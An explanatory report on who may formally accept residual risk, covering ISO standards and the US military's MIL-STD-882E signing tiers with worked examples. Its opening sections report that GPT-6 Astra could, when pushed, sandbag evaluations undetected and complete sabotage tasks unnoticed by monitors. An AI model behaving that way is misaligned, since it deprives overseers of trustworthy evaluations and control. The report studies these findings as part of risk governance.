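# Formal acceptance of residual risk: what the record should contain and who may sign it

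## What it means to accept a residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its safeguards. Most hazardous undertakings, such as a new aircraft, a bank's credit model or a piece of software, leave some, and an organisation that goes ahead accepts it, often without anyone writing this down. Some fields, however, require a particular person to state the remaining risk in a document and sign for it, with rules on how to rate the risk, who may sign, whose agreement the signatory needs and when the signature lapses.

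OpenAI made a decision of this sort in September 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and it judged its safeguards sufficient for release. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help), Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's refusals therefore sometimes fail, but the remaining 8.5% is not a probability of harm, because automated classifiers and account monitoring back them up.

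Two days later, on the day of release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a different weakness. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning was less useful for this than its predecessor's. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI said these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall.

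OpenAI released a model with known gaps in its protection, and it may have been right to do so. But both posts use "we" throughout and name no individual, so they don't show who was entitled to accept the remaining risk. The "Critical" label doesn't help here either. It is a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the company's rules require more safeguards. It describes the model before those safeguards, so it doesn't measure the risk that remained on the day of release.

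### The terms

*Risk Management* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2022), the identical Indian edition of ISO 31073, the international vocabulary of risk management, defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after risk treatment". Treatment covers anything an organisation does to modify a risk. The standard defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". A formal acceptance also requires that the person making the decision is entitled to make it.

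The definitions of residual risk and risk acceptance are not quite consistent. According to a note in the vocabulary, residual risk can include unidentified risk, but nobody can make an informed decision about a particular risk that nobody has identified. A signature therefore covers less risk than the organisation carries. For example, someone at OpenAI could accept the monitor evasion that its testers had measured, but not a weakness they had missed, even though the public would still be exposed to that weakness.

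The acceptance authority is the person or body entitled to accept a risk of a given level. This role differs from that of the risk owner, who is accountable for managing a particular risk. For example, a head of security might own the risk of cyber misuse, running the classifiers and answering for their performance, but have no right to accept on the company's behalf the risk of misuse that the classifiers miss. Some organisations give both roles to one person. Others use authority tiers, which require a more senior acceptance authority for higher risks, as in the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E.

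An organisation can also set an acceptance limit, a level of residual risk above which nobody inside it may accept the risk. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose such a limit for companies that train the most capable AI models. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A developer whose controls could not keep the risk below the limit would have to pause development until they could. They argue that regulators should, in principle, set the limit, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did when it required catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. They call the limit a "risk tolerance", but ISO uses that phrase more loosely for an organisation's readiness to bear the residual risk, so this section uses "acceptance limit"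 instead.

Concurrence is the required agreement of a second party, without which the acceptance authority's signature is not valid. Someone who is only consulted may influence the decision but cannot block it.

### Other ways to respond to a risk

ISO's general guidance, *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), lists seven options for treating a risk. An organisation can avoid the risk by not starting or not continuing the activity, or reduce it by removing the source, making the harmful event less likely or making the consequences milder. It can also share the risk through contracts or insurance, take on more risk to pursue an opportunity, or retain the risk "by informed decision". These options can be combined, and in practice an organisation usually retains whatever risk remains after applying the others.

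OpenAI reduced, retained and avoided risk in the same season. It reduced the risk from Astra by limiting the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, which, according to Fortune (2026), included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme. It retained the remaining risk. It avoided the risk from the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, by deciding not to release it after internal tests showed that it fell short of the company's safety standards, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Avoidance can be temporary. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the models the company holds back when it needs more time.

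Sharing a risk, for example through insurance, gives false comfort more often than the other options. Insurance pays for a loss, but it does not restore a hospital network that an attacker has shut down. A developer that has bought insurance still has a residual risk to accept for harms of that kind.

### Waivers, technical approvals and safety cases

Several other documents look like an acceptance and may carry the same signature. One is a waiver, which is permission to depart from a requirement. If a company's policy demands an outside test before every release and the company ships without one, somebody has to waive the test, but the waiver might add no risk if the model is harmless. The reverse case matters more. A product can satisfy every requirement in force and still leave a serious risk, which no waiver covers because nobody has broken a rule. The follow-up also differs. ISO calls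 the failure to fulfil a requirement a nonconformity, and its management standards require an organisation to react to one and correct it where applicable. An organisation that accepts a risk has a duty to monitor and review it.

A technical approval is a specialist's judgement that a design meets its specification or that an analysis is sound. An engineer can truthfully certify that a test was well run and that it found a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. It is a separate decision whether that chance is tolerable, given what the product is for and who would get hurt, and the engineer may have no authority to make it. Organisations easily confuse the two. OpenAI wrote in the November post that its Safety Advisory Group may review its determinations and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, but neither role amounts to accepting the risk.

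A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. OpenAI has recently introduced safety cases, and a research literature now adapts them to AI. A safety case is the best argument an acceptance authority could ask for, but because its writers are arguing for a conclusion, the authority still has to decide whether to believe them, and then whether to proceed. The acceptance record documents the decision on whether to proceed, along with the risk, the evidence, the conditions and the signatory.

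### What ISO 31000 asks for and what it leaves open

ISO 31000 describes risk treatment as a loop. The organisation chooses its options, carries them out, assesses whether they worked and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the organisation treats the risk further.

Under the guidance, decision-makers should be "aware of the nature and extent of the remaining risk". Analysts should also tell them what may have distorted the analysis, including differences of opinion, biases, the quality of the information, the assumptions and exclusions, and the limits of the techniques. This partly addresses the problem of unidentified risk, because signatories can learn how hard anyone looked for weaknesses that they cannot see themselves. The organisation should then document the remaining risk, monitor and review it, and treat it further where appropriate. Retaining a risk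 by informed decision therefore does not meet the guidance if nobody reviews the risk after signing.

When no treatment works well enough, ISO advises the organisation to record the risk and keep it under ongoing review. That advice does not include a duty to stop the activity. Such a duty can only come from the organisation's own criteria, in which ISO elsewhere advises it to specify how much risk, and of what type, it may or may not take. Those criteria set an acceptance limit only if they include a firm ceiling rather than a vague statement of risk appetite.

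ISO 31000 gives little guidance on who may accept a residual risk. Under the standard, top management should assign authority "at appropriate levels" of the organisation. The organisation should identify where, when and how it makes different types of decision, and who makes them. It should also have the results of risk evaluation validated at appropriate levels. The treatment plan should identify the people accountable for approving it, but approving the plan is not the same as accepting the risk that remains after treatment. The standard doesn't define what makes a level appropriate or link the size of a risk to the rank of the person who may accept it. A company that let product managers accept catastrophic risks would be hard to fault on the text alone, provided it had judged that level appropriate and told everyone so.

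ISO does not advise that authority should rise with risk. This is reasonable for a sole trader, which ISO's vocabulary counts as an organisation and which has no higher rank to escalate to. The guidance is meant for any organisation in any sector, but ISO could have limited such advice to organisations with ranks. The text may still change, because ISO's *Risk management* project page lists a committee draft of a third edition, on which the comment period has closed.

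### Risk owners or designated management

Two of the standards that ISO wrote jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) contain requirements, phrased with "shall", whereas ISO 31000 contains only guidance.

ISO/IEC 27001, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), requires an organisation to set criteria for accepting risks and to identify the risk owners (clause 6.1.2). The organisation must then obtain the risk owners' approval of the treatment plan and their acceptance of the residual risks (clause 6.1.3 f). An organisation that claims conformity cannot leave out either clause. The standard settles the question that ISO 31000 leaves open by having the person who manages the risk also accept it. The risk owner probably understands the risk better than anyone more senior, but she may be judging her own work. Clause 6.1.3 f) does not require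 larger risks to go to more senior owners.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the equivalent standard for AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2023) publishes an identical edition, and CEN's *Information technology* (2026) adopts it as a European standard. The relevant clause is again 6.1.3, but here the organisation must obtain approval "from the designated management" for the treatment plan and for acceptance of the residual AI risks. This moves the decision from the risk owner to management, which is a small step towards the military model. The clause does not specify which managers an organisation should designate, so a team lead and a chief executive would both qualify. Clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to determine the level of each risk, but the standard does not tie the choice of approver to that level.

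The AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, also covers losses to people outside the organisation. ISO/IEC 27001 deals with losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability for the organisation's information, while ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to assess consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies. This suits a case like Astra, where the victims of a cyberattack would mostly be strangers to OpenAI, but it makes consent a harder problem. ISO's vocabulary describes risk retention as accepting the benefit of gain or the burden of loss from a risk. That makes sense when both fall on the same organisation, but when a company's managers accept a risk to the public, the company keeps most of the gain while other people bear much of the loss.

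### Why the choice of signatory matters

There are reasons to care who signs even when the analysis is sound, and the most practical is money. A signatory who can neither pay for another safeguard nor stop the project has no real option but to sign. Before Astra's release, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, held back a large training run until 28 August and delayed the release itself. It also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it called significant compute cost. A specialist with no say over computing budgets or launch dates could have recommended these measures but not ordered them.

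Naming a signatory also makes someone accountable afterwards. ISO 31000 includes the sentence "Everyone in an organization has responsibility for managing risk", which is true but of little use to an investigator. Campos and colleagues want the risk owner to be a person, individually responsible for a particular risk. A named signatory has reason to read the evidence carefully, because she will have to explain the decision if it goes wrong. Naming someone who lacks power can invite scapegoating, since a company can have a junior employee sign and blame her later. This is a good reason to choose the signatory carefully, but a weak reason to name no one.

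The hardest consideration is distance from the schedule. A delay has certain and immediate consequences for a launch manager, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain, comes later and falls largely on others. Senior executives, who have the authority to stop a launch, face this pressure too. When Anthropic, a rival developer, paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had gone public eleven days before his essay appeared and faced pressure to manage investors' expectations. Amodei paused anyway, so this pressure does not always decide the outcome.

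Seniority therefore gives a person power over the decision but not independence from the launch date. Campos and colleagues propose board oversight of senior management and an audit function that is shielded from peer pressure and can challenge a decision. Requiring someone else to concur would go further, since the launch could not proceed on the senior person's signature alone.

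## How the US military matches the signatory to the risk

ISO leaves each organisation to decide how senior a person must be to accept a given risk. The US military specifies this in advance in two documents. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, is the standard for rating a risk as High, Serious, Medium or Low. The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), also called DoD Instruction 5000.88, lists the officials who may accept a risk at each level.

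The rules apply to the systems the department buys, such as aircraft, vehicles, weapons and their software, from design to disposal. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. The standard therefore doesn't cover deliberate harm, such as attacks. Risk is the combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. Contractors may do much of the analysis, but only government officials accept the risk.

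### From hazard to risk level

The program manager, the government official who runs the programme, first works with the contractor to write a plan for handling hazards and having the right authority accept them. Engineers then search systematically for hazards in the hardware, the software, the points where people and machines interact, and the conditions in which troops will use the system. They draw on accident data and experience with older systems, and they must consider the public as well as military personnel. Each hazard goes into a hazard tracking system, a database open to both the contractor and the government. It holds the ratings, the safeguards, the evidence that the safeguards work and, eventually, the acceptance.

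Next, the engineers assign the mishap that each hazard could cause to one of four severity categories. A mishap belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's limits.

| Severity | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
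| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The monetary loss includes repairs, clean-up, the cost of injuries and any known fines. An accident that wrecks a $12 million radar without hurting anyone is therefore Catastrophic, as is an accident that kills one person.

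Probability has six levels, A to F. The standard describes each level in words, once for a single item and once for a fleet, and an appendix gives example numerical ranges. The table below uses the fleet wording.

| Probability | Across a fleet or inventory | Example range |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Continuously experienced | 1 in 10 or more |
| Probable (B) | Will occur frequently | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 |
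| Occasional (C) | Will occur several times | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely, but can reasonably be expected to occur | 1 in 1 million to under 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable (E) | Unlikely to occur, but possible | Under 1 in 1 million |
| Eliminated (F) | Incapable of occurring | None |

The appendix is guidance, so a programme may define its levels with other numbers if it documents them. The programme must also choose a unit of exposure, because a probability of one in a million could refer to a flight hour, a missile firing, a year of service or the whole life of a vehicle. A mishap that is Improbable per flight hour may be Occasional over an aircraft's life. Representative data on how often a mishap happens are generally preferable to judgement, but where there are none, engineers must rely on the verbal descriptions.

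Level F is only for hazards that have been eliminated. A programme cannot reach it through training, warnings or protective equipment, because the hazard still exists and someone may ignore the warning.

Severity and probability together form a code, such as 1A for a Catastrophic mishap that is Frequent. The matrix converts each code into a risk level.

| | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) | Eliminated (F) |
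|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic (1)** | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| **Critical (2)** | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| **Marginal (3)** | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| **Negligible (4)** | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

A programme needs formal approval under its service's or agency's policy to use different definitions or a different matrix, and it must derive them from the standard's own tables. Otherwise, a program manager could redraw the matrix to turn a High risk into a Medium one.

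### Reducing the risk and rating it again

The first rating, which the standard calls the initial risk, remains on file as a fixed baseline. The programme then looks for ways to reduce the risk, in a set order of preference:

1. Choose a design or material that removes the hazard.
2. Change the design so that the mishap is less severe or less likely.
3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt the mishap.
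4. Add warning devices.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

The measures are listed from most to least effective. The last ones depend on people noticing and remembering things, so a programme should avoid relying on them alone when the mishap would be Catastrophic or Critical. If it cannot eliminate the hazard, it should reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance, which means that cost and time are considered before anyone signs.

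The program manager sets a target risk, the level that the chosen safeguards should achieve. Engineers must then show, through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, that the safeguards are in place and work. The official who accepts the risk relies on its rating at the time of the decision, so a safeguard not yet fitted should not lower that rating.

### Who may sign

Instruction 5000.88 sets three tiers of authority for accepting risk. High risks are accepted by the Component Acquisition Executive, who is in charge of acquisition for a whole military department or defence agency. The Defense Acquisition Executive, who has the equivalent role for the entire Department of Defense, may accept them instead. Serious risks go to someone at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes. The program manager accepts Medium and Low risks. If several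 services share a programme, the lead service provides the officials who accept its risks.

Someone may accept risk at every level, including High. The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", so it has no acceptance limit of the kind that Campos and colleagues propose for AI developers. A Component Acquisition Executive may accept a 1A risk, a Catastrophic mishap that happens frequently, if she is willing to sign for it and no other law or regulation forbids it. The scheme controls who makes the decision and relies on that person to refuse risks that are too high.

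The programme's lead systems engineer must document that the right authority has accepted the risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to a known hazard. Exposure often begins long before a system enters service, since test crews may be the first people at risk. The standard therefore uses the term "event risk" for the risk of a particular hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a test, a demonstration or fielding (placing the system in operational use). One system may need several acceptances, each for a different event.

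For Serious and High risks, a user representative must also formally concur before the authority decides. When the system enters service, the representative is a command or agency that the department has designated to represent the users. For a test or other earlier event, it is the command or agency responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed to the risk. The representative must be a peer of the acceptance authority. A program executive officer cannot rely on the agreement of a captain who uses the equipment, because a junior officer would find it hard to refuse.

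The representative also takes part in the process for Medium and Low risks, but the program manager can accept these alone, without formal concurrence, even though she is also accountable for the programme's cost and schedule. She has to report the status of risks and acceptance decisions at technical reviews, so other officials can still see some of what she has accepted. The instruction requires wider programme reviews and fielding decisions to cover all Serious and High risks, but does not require them to cover Medium and Low ones.

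### Why a possible death can be a Medium risk

The risk level, which determines who must sign, depends on both severity and probability, so a risk that could kill someone does not always need the most senior official's signature. A Catastrophic mishap with a probability below one in a million is coded 1E, which is Medium, so the program manager may accept the risk without the user representative's concurrence. An injury that causes someone to miss a day of work is coded 3A if it happens frequently. That is Serious, so it needs a more senior signature and the user representative's concurrence.

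Expected losses show why this can be sensible. A loss of $100,000, the smallest that counts as Marginal, has an expected cost of $10,000 per unit of exposure if its probability is one in ten, while a loss of $10 million has an expected cost of less than $10 if its probability is below one in a million. Frequent injuries and breakdowns deserve more attention from senior people. Otherwise, they would spend their time on remote possibilities, because almost any large machine could conceivably kill someone.

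The comparison is less reassuring for very large losses, because the Catastrophic category has no upper limit. A $10 billion loss with a probability of just under one in a million has an expected cost of almost $10,000 but is still rated Medium.

### One hazard from first rating to signature

In a hypothetical example, the Army is buying 1,000 armoured vehicles, each with a heavy hydraulic ramp at the back. If a hose bursts while the ramp is raised, the ramp could fall and kill a soldier standing underneath, so the severity is Catastrophic.

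The programme chooses the service life of one vehicle as its unit of exposure and adopts the appendix's numerical ranges. Engineers estimate a 1 in 10 chance that a hose will burst with the ramp raised at some point in a vehicle's life. They also estimate a 1 in 20 chance that somebody will be underneath when it happens. The probability of a death is therefore:

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 5 in 1,000 per vehicle

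That makes the probability Occasional and the risk code 1C, which is High. Across 1,000 vehicles, the Army should expect about five deaths, which fits the description "will occur several times". If the programme did nothing more, only the Component Acquisition Executive (or the Defense Acquisition Executive) could accept the risk.

The engineers work through the order of preference. A vehicle without a ramp would eliminate the hazard, but crews need the ramp to load stretchers. A lighter ramp would still be heavy enough to kill. An engineered device is more promising: a valve that closes when fluid rushes out of the hose and so holds the ramp in place. If the valve fails in 1 burst out of 50, the new probability is:

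0.005 ÷ 50 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 per vehicle

The mishap's probability is now Remote. The ramp is as heavy as before, so the severity has not changed. That makes the code 1D and the target risk Serious. The expected number of deaths across the fleet has fallen from five to 0.1.

To test the estimate for the valve, engineers simulate a burst 150 times on a rig, and the valve holds every time. If its true failure rate were 1 in 50, the probability of 150 successes in a row would be 0.98^150, or just under 5%. The result therefore supports the estimate for conditions like those on the rig, but valves that have spent ten years in mud may behave differently. The programme enters the evidence in the hazard tracking system and rates the risk again, still as 1D and Serious.

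The program manager cannot sign for a Serious risk, so she sends it to the program executive officer. The officer needs formal concurrence from a representative of equal standing in the command that will use the vehicles. The representative might instead ask why the program has not fitted a second safeguard. Soldiers may start using the ramp once the representative has concurred and the officer has accepted the risk. If soldiers tried out a prototype without the valve, the risk would still be High, and the Component Acquisition Executive would have to accept it before the trial.

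A second safeguard would change the signatory. Suppose the programme adds a mechanical latch that fails once in 200 bursts. If the latch and the valve fail independently of each other, the probability becomes:

0.0001 ÷ 200 = 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million per vehicle

The code is now 1E and the risk is Medium, so the program manager could accept it alone. The latch makes the ramp safer and shortens the approval process, which gives her an incentive to pay for it. But she also has an incentive to believe that the two devices are independent. If the same corrosion can disable both, the true probability may be close to 1 in 10,000, and the decision should have gone to someone more senior.

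Whoever signs, the programme records the acceptance in the hazard tracking system. The government also keeps the documents that supported the decision, including the system's exact configuration, for the life of the system.

### When the software work is incomplete

The ramp calculation depended on failure rates for hoses and valves, which engineers can measure. Software is harder. Under the standard, nobody can base the probability that a single software function will fail on historical data, because software is generally written for one application. Engineers therefore combine the severity of the mishap with the amount of control that the software has over the hardware. There are five software control categories:

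- **Autonomous (1):** the software controls hardware that could cause harm, and nothing can detect a fault and intervene safely in time.
- **Semi-autonomous (2):** the software controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. The category also includes displays that require an operator to act immediately to prevent a mishap.
- **Redundant fault tolerant (3):** the software issues commands that something or someone else must complete, and there are several independent protections against each hazardous condition. Software that produces critical information for decisions also belongs here if it has the same kind of protection.
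- **Influential (4):** the software gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator's action.
- **No safety impact (5):** the software neither controls such hardware nor provides safety-significant information.

The control category and the severity together determine a software criticality index from 1 to 5. The index sets the minimum amount of analysis and testing, which the standard calls the level of rigour, but it is not a risk rating. If the programme does not complete that work, Table VI of the standard gives the resulting risk level.

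| Index | Control category and severity | Minimum work | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Category 1 with Catastrophic or Critical; category 2 with Catastrophic | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Category 2 with Critical; category 3 with Catastrophic | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
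| 3 | Category 1 or 2 with Marginal; category 3 with Critical; category 4 with Catastrophic | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Categories 1 to 4 in all other combinations | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | Category 5 with any severity | None | Not a safety matter |

Suppose software lowers the vehicle's ramp automatically and nothing could stop the ramp in time if the software went wrong. The software is in category 1, the mishap is Catastrophic and the index is 1. If the program runs out of time and skips the code analysis, it must document the software's contribution to the risk as High, even though nobody has found a fault. The program manager must then document her decision either to pay for the missing analysis or to prepare a formal risk assessment and ask the Component Acquisition Executive to accept a High risk, with the user representative's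 concurrence.

Under an ordinary rating, a programme could benefit from not analysing its code, because its engineers would have no known faults to report and might rate the risk as low in good faith. Table VI removes that benefit by treating missing evidence as a risk in itself, with a signatory to match. It also gives the program manager a practical reason to finish the analysis, which she may find easier than an awkward conversation with a senior official.

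The rule is weaker for indices 3 and 4, where incomplete work produces a Medium or Low risk that the program manager may accept herself. Because she also decides whether to fund the work, she can decline to fund it and then accept the resulting risk. She can do this even when the possible mishap is Catastrophic, provided the software only influences an operator's decisions.

If the programme does complete the work, its findings feed into the overall assessment of the hazard. An appendix suggests a way to rate a software defect without estimating its probability, by counting the interlocks or human actions that could still prevent a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. The defect's contribution to risk is High if no independent interlock remains, Serious if one interlock or human action remains, Medium if two remain, and Low if three remain. This method is guidance rather than a requirement, but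 it is useful when nobody can defend a probability such as one in a million.

### Where the rules stand in 2026

According to Smith's *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (2008), the military has had a system safety standard since July 1969. The practice of rating risks in one document and naming who may accept them in another goes back at least to revision D, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000). Revision D required the "appropriate authority" to accept residual mishap risk and referred readers to a separate regulation that identified that authority. Revision E followed in May 2012 and restored detailed task descriptions that the government and industry had asked for, raised the dollar limits, introduced the "Eliminated" level and added the software techniques.

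The three tiers have been stable for years. A November 2013 version of Instruction 5000.02, quoted in a National Defense Industrial Association briefing (NDIA, 2014), named the same officials for the same risk levels. Unlike that version, the 2020 instruction allows the Defense Acquisition Executive to accept High risks and has the lead systems engineer, rather than the program manager, document acceptances.

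The list's location has caused more confusion than its content. The 2012 text of the standard refers readers to Instruction 5000.02 for the authorities. In January 2020, the Department of Defense gave that number to a new instruction, *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020). In November 2020, Instruction 5000.88 replaced the systems engineering part of the old 5000.02, and the list of authorities is now in its paragraph 3.6.e. Change 1 to the standard, dated 27 September 2023, updated the reference. According to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), the standard's scope now refers to the "applicable" instruction in the 5000 series without giving a number.

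Some secondary summaries still cite the old instruction. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, for example, gives the standard's date as September 2023 but names 5000.02 instead of 5000.88 as the source of the authorities. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of instructions under the department's new name, still shows 5000.88 with its original date of 18 November 2020 and no changes.

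Revision F has been under discussion for several years. The department first considered replacing the military standard with a civilian one. Hales (2023) reported that a working group had identified 31 candidates and would accept a replacement only if it met all ten essential criteria. One criterion was a compatible risk matrix with a formal requirement for risk acceptance. By the following year, the work had moved towards revising the existing standard. DeLuca (2024) listed 62 gaps in revision E and six review meetings between August and October that year. If the working group recommended a revision and the approving body agreed, the Air Force would prepare revision F in increments, and revision G would follow.

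GlobalSpec lists Change 1 as the latest version of MIL-STD-882E. The Department of the Air Force's safety supplement *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, dated 1 May 2026, also still refers to High risk under that standard.

The reorganisation of military purchasing has had a more direct effect on who signs, because it changes the role of program executive officers, who accept Serious risks. In November 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to restructure their program executive offices and create "portfolio acquisition executives", DefenseScoop reported. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) described the change as eliminating program executive officers, with two years to move all major acquisition activities to the new model.

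The services have moved quickly to reorganise acquisition. *Army identifies leadership slate for sweeping acquisition overhaul* (Sherman, 2025) reports that the Army chose leaders for six portfolios that would replace a dozen program executive offices over the following year. The U.S. Navy announced five portfolio organisations in *Navy Reshapes Warfighting Acquisition System*, and the U.S. Air Force announced new executives for all 17 of its portfolios in *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*.

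The Pentagon has replaced program executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, but Instruction 5000.88 still refers to the "program executive officer-level". The natural reading is that a portfolio acquisition executive now accepts Serious risks. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) supports this reading for the Air Force, where the new title took effect on 4 July 2026. It treats the two titles as synonymous in the service's process model until the relevant policies change. The model cannot amend a department-wide instruction, but programme staff would have little reason to read the instruction differently.

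The tier for High risks appears to be unchanged. The new executives report directly to their Service Acquisition Executive, according to MeriTalk, and that official is the Component Acquisition Executive for a military department. The Air Force has delegated many programme decisions to its portfolio executives, including whether a programme may pass to its next stage, but accepting a High risk is a separate authority, which the instruction still reserves for the Component Acquisition Executive.

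The definition of the user representative also needs updating. In the 2012 text, the representative for fielding decisions is a command or agency designated through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the military's process for setting requirements. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records that a new process replaced this system on 15 January 2026. Designations made under the old system can presumably continue for existing programmes, but a new programme will need another way to establish whose concurrence counts.

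The new executives also face different incentives. Holland & Knight describes monthly progress reviews and scorecards that track how long each portfolio takes to get from a validated need to equipment in the field. An executive who delays a vehicle to add a second lock to its ramp will therefore score worse, at least in the short term. The same executive decides whether to accept the Serious risk of going without the lock, so the user representative's power to withhold concurrence is a more important check now than when the department wrote the rule.

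## How a rating can send the decision to the wrong person

Under the military's rules, a program manager may accept a Medium risk alone but must send a Serious one to a more senior official. Her own staff and contractor produce the rating that determines who must sign. If they rate a Serious risk as Medium, she can accept a risk that she has no authority to accept, and the paperwork will still look complete because her signature matches the rating. An honest mistake can come from the way the program divides up its hazards, from the matrix itself, or from a poor guess about probability, but a project under pressure also has reason to prefer the lower rating.

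### Many small risks with one large total

Suppose a system has 200 independent hazards. Each could kill someone, and each has a probability of 5 in 10 million over the system's life. That is below one in a million, so every hazard gets the code 1E and a Medium rating. The program manager signs 200 times, and no user representative has to concur. The probability that at least one of the hazards causes a death is:

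1 − (1 − 0.0000005)^200 ≈ 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

A single hazard with that probability would be rated Remote, which makes the code 1D and the risk Serious. The armoured vehicle's ramp had the same probability after the engineers fitted a valve, and the program executive officer had to accept that risk. The crew faces equal danger in both cases, but here nobody above the program manager has to accept it.

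Two hazards of this size total just under one in a million, and a third takes the total over that boundary. The result therefore depends heavily on how finely engineers divide their hazards. One engineer might record a burst hose as a single hazard, while another lists every length of hose, fitting and seal, each with a lower probability. MIL-STD-882E distinguishes a hazard from the causal factors that trigger it, which discourages the crudest splitting, but two reasonable engineers could still disagree about which is which.

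The standard's rules for rating and accepting risk don't correct for this. The Department of Defense requires a programme to assess the potential mishaps "for each hazard" (section 4.3.3) and requires the appropriate authority to accept the risks (section 4.3.7), but neither section requires a total of those risks.

The Department of Defense's *RIO Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2023), which covers risks, issues and opportunities, comes closer. It advises programmes to consider aggregate risk, because several risks together may endanger a programme more than any one of them. To find the combined effect on cost or schedule, it suggests Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with random inputs. But the guide is mainly about whether a programme will meet its cost, schedule and performance targets, and its lowest likelihood band starts at 1%, far above any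 probability in the example. It also recommends showing safety hazards to senior officials at key decision points, but only those that are currently high, so the 200 Medium hazards would not appear.

An obvious remedy is to add up the hazards before deciding who signs. The expected number of mishaps is the sum of the individual expectations, whether or not the hazards are independent:

200 × 0.0000005 = 0.0001

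If engineers divide one hazard into ten, the sum stays the same, so splitting no longer changes the signatory.

However, probabilities can be summed only if they are numbers and use the same unit of exposure. A risk per flight hour can't be added to a risk per missile firing until one of them is converted. The *RIO Management Guide* warns that its own scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank risks but don't show how far apart they are, and the same is true of MIL-STD-882E's verbal levels. If engineers have rated 200 hazards Improbable without estimating a probability for each, the total could be anything from almost zero to 2 in 10,000.

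The larger difficulty is that the matrix's boundaries suit single hazards. Almost any warship or aircraft has more than three hazards that could kill someone, so its total risk would often be Serious or High, and senior officials would have to sign for nearly everything. A programme could avoid this by letting the same officials keep accepting the individual hazards and asking a more senior official to accept the total once, on a scale designed for totals.

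### Cox's critique of risk matrices

Even a correct estimate can lead to a misleading rating. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) listed 882C, an earlier revision of the military standard, among the documents that had encouraged organisations to adopt matrices. He noted that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions. He then compared matrix ratings mathematically with a quantitative measure of risk, such as probability multiplied by loss.

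Three hypothetical hazards show the problems he found. Each threatens only property and is rated under MIL-STD-882E, using the example probability ranges in the standard's appendix.

| Hazard | Loss | Probability | Expected loss | Code and risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 9 in 10,000 | $9,000 | 1D, Serious |
| B | $10 million | 2 in 1 million | $20 | 1D, Serious |
| C | $90,000 | 1 in 2 | $45,000 | 4A, Medium |

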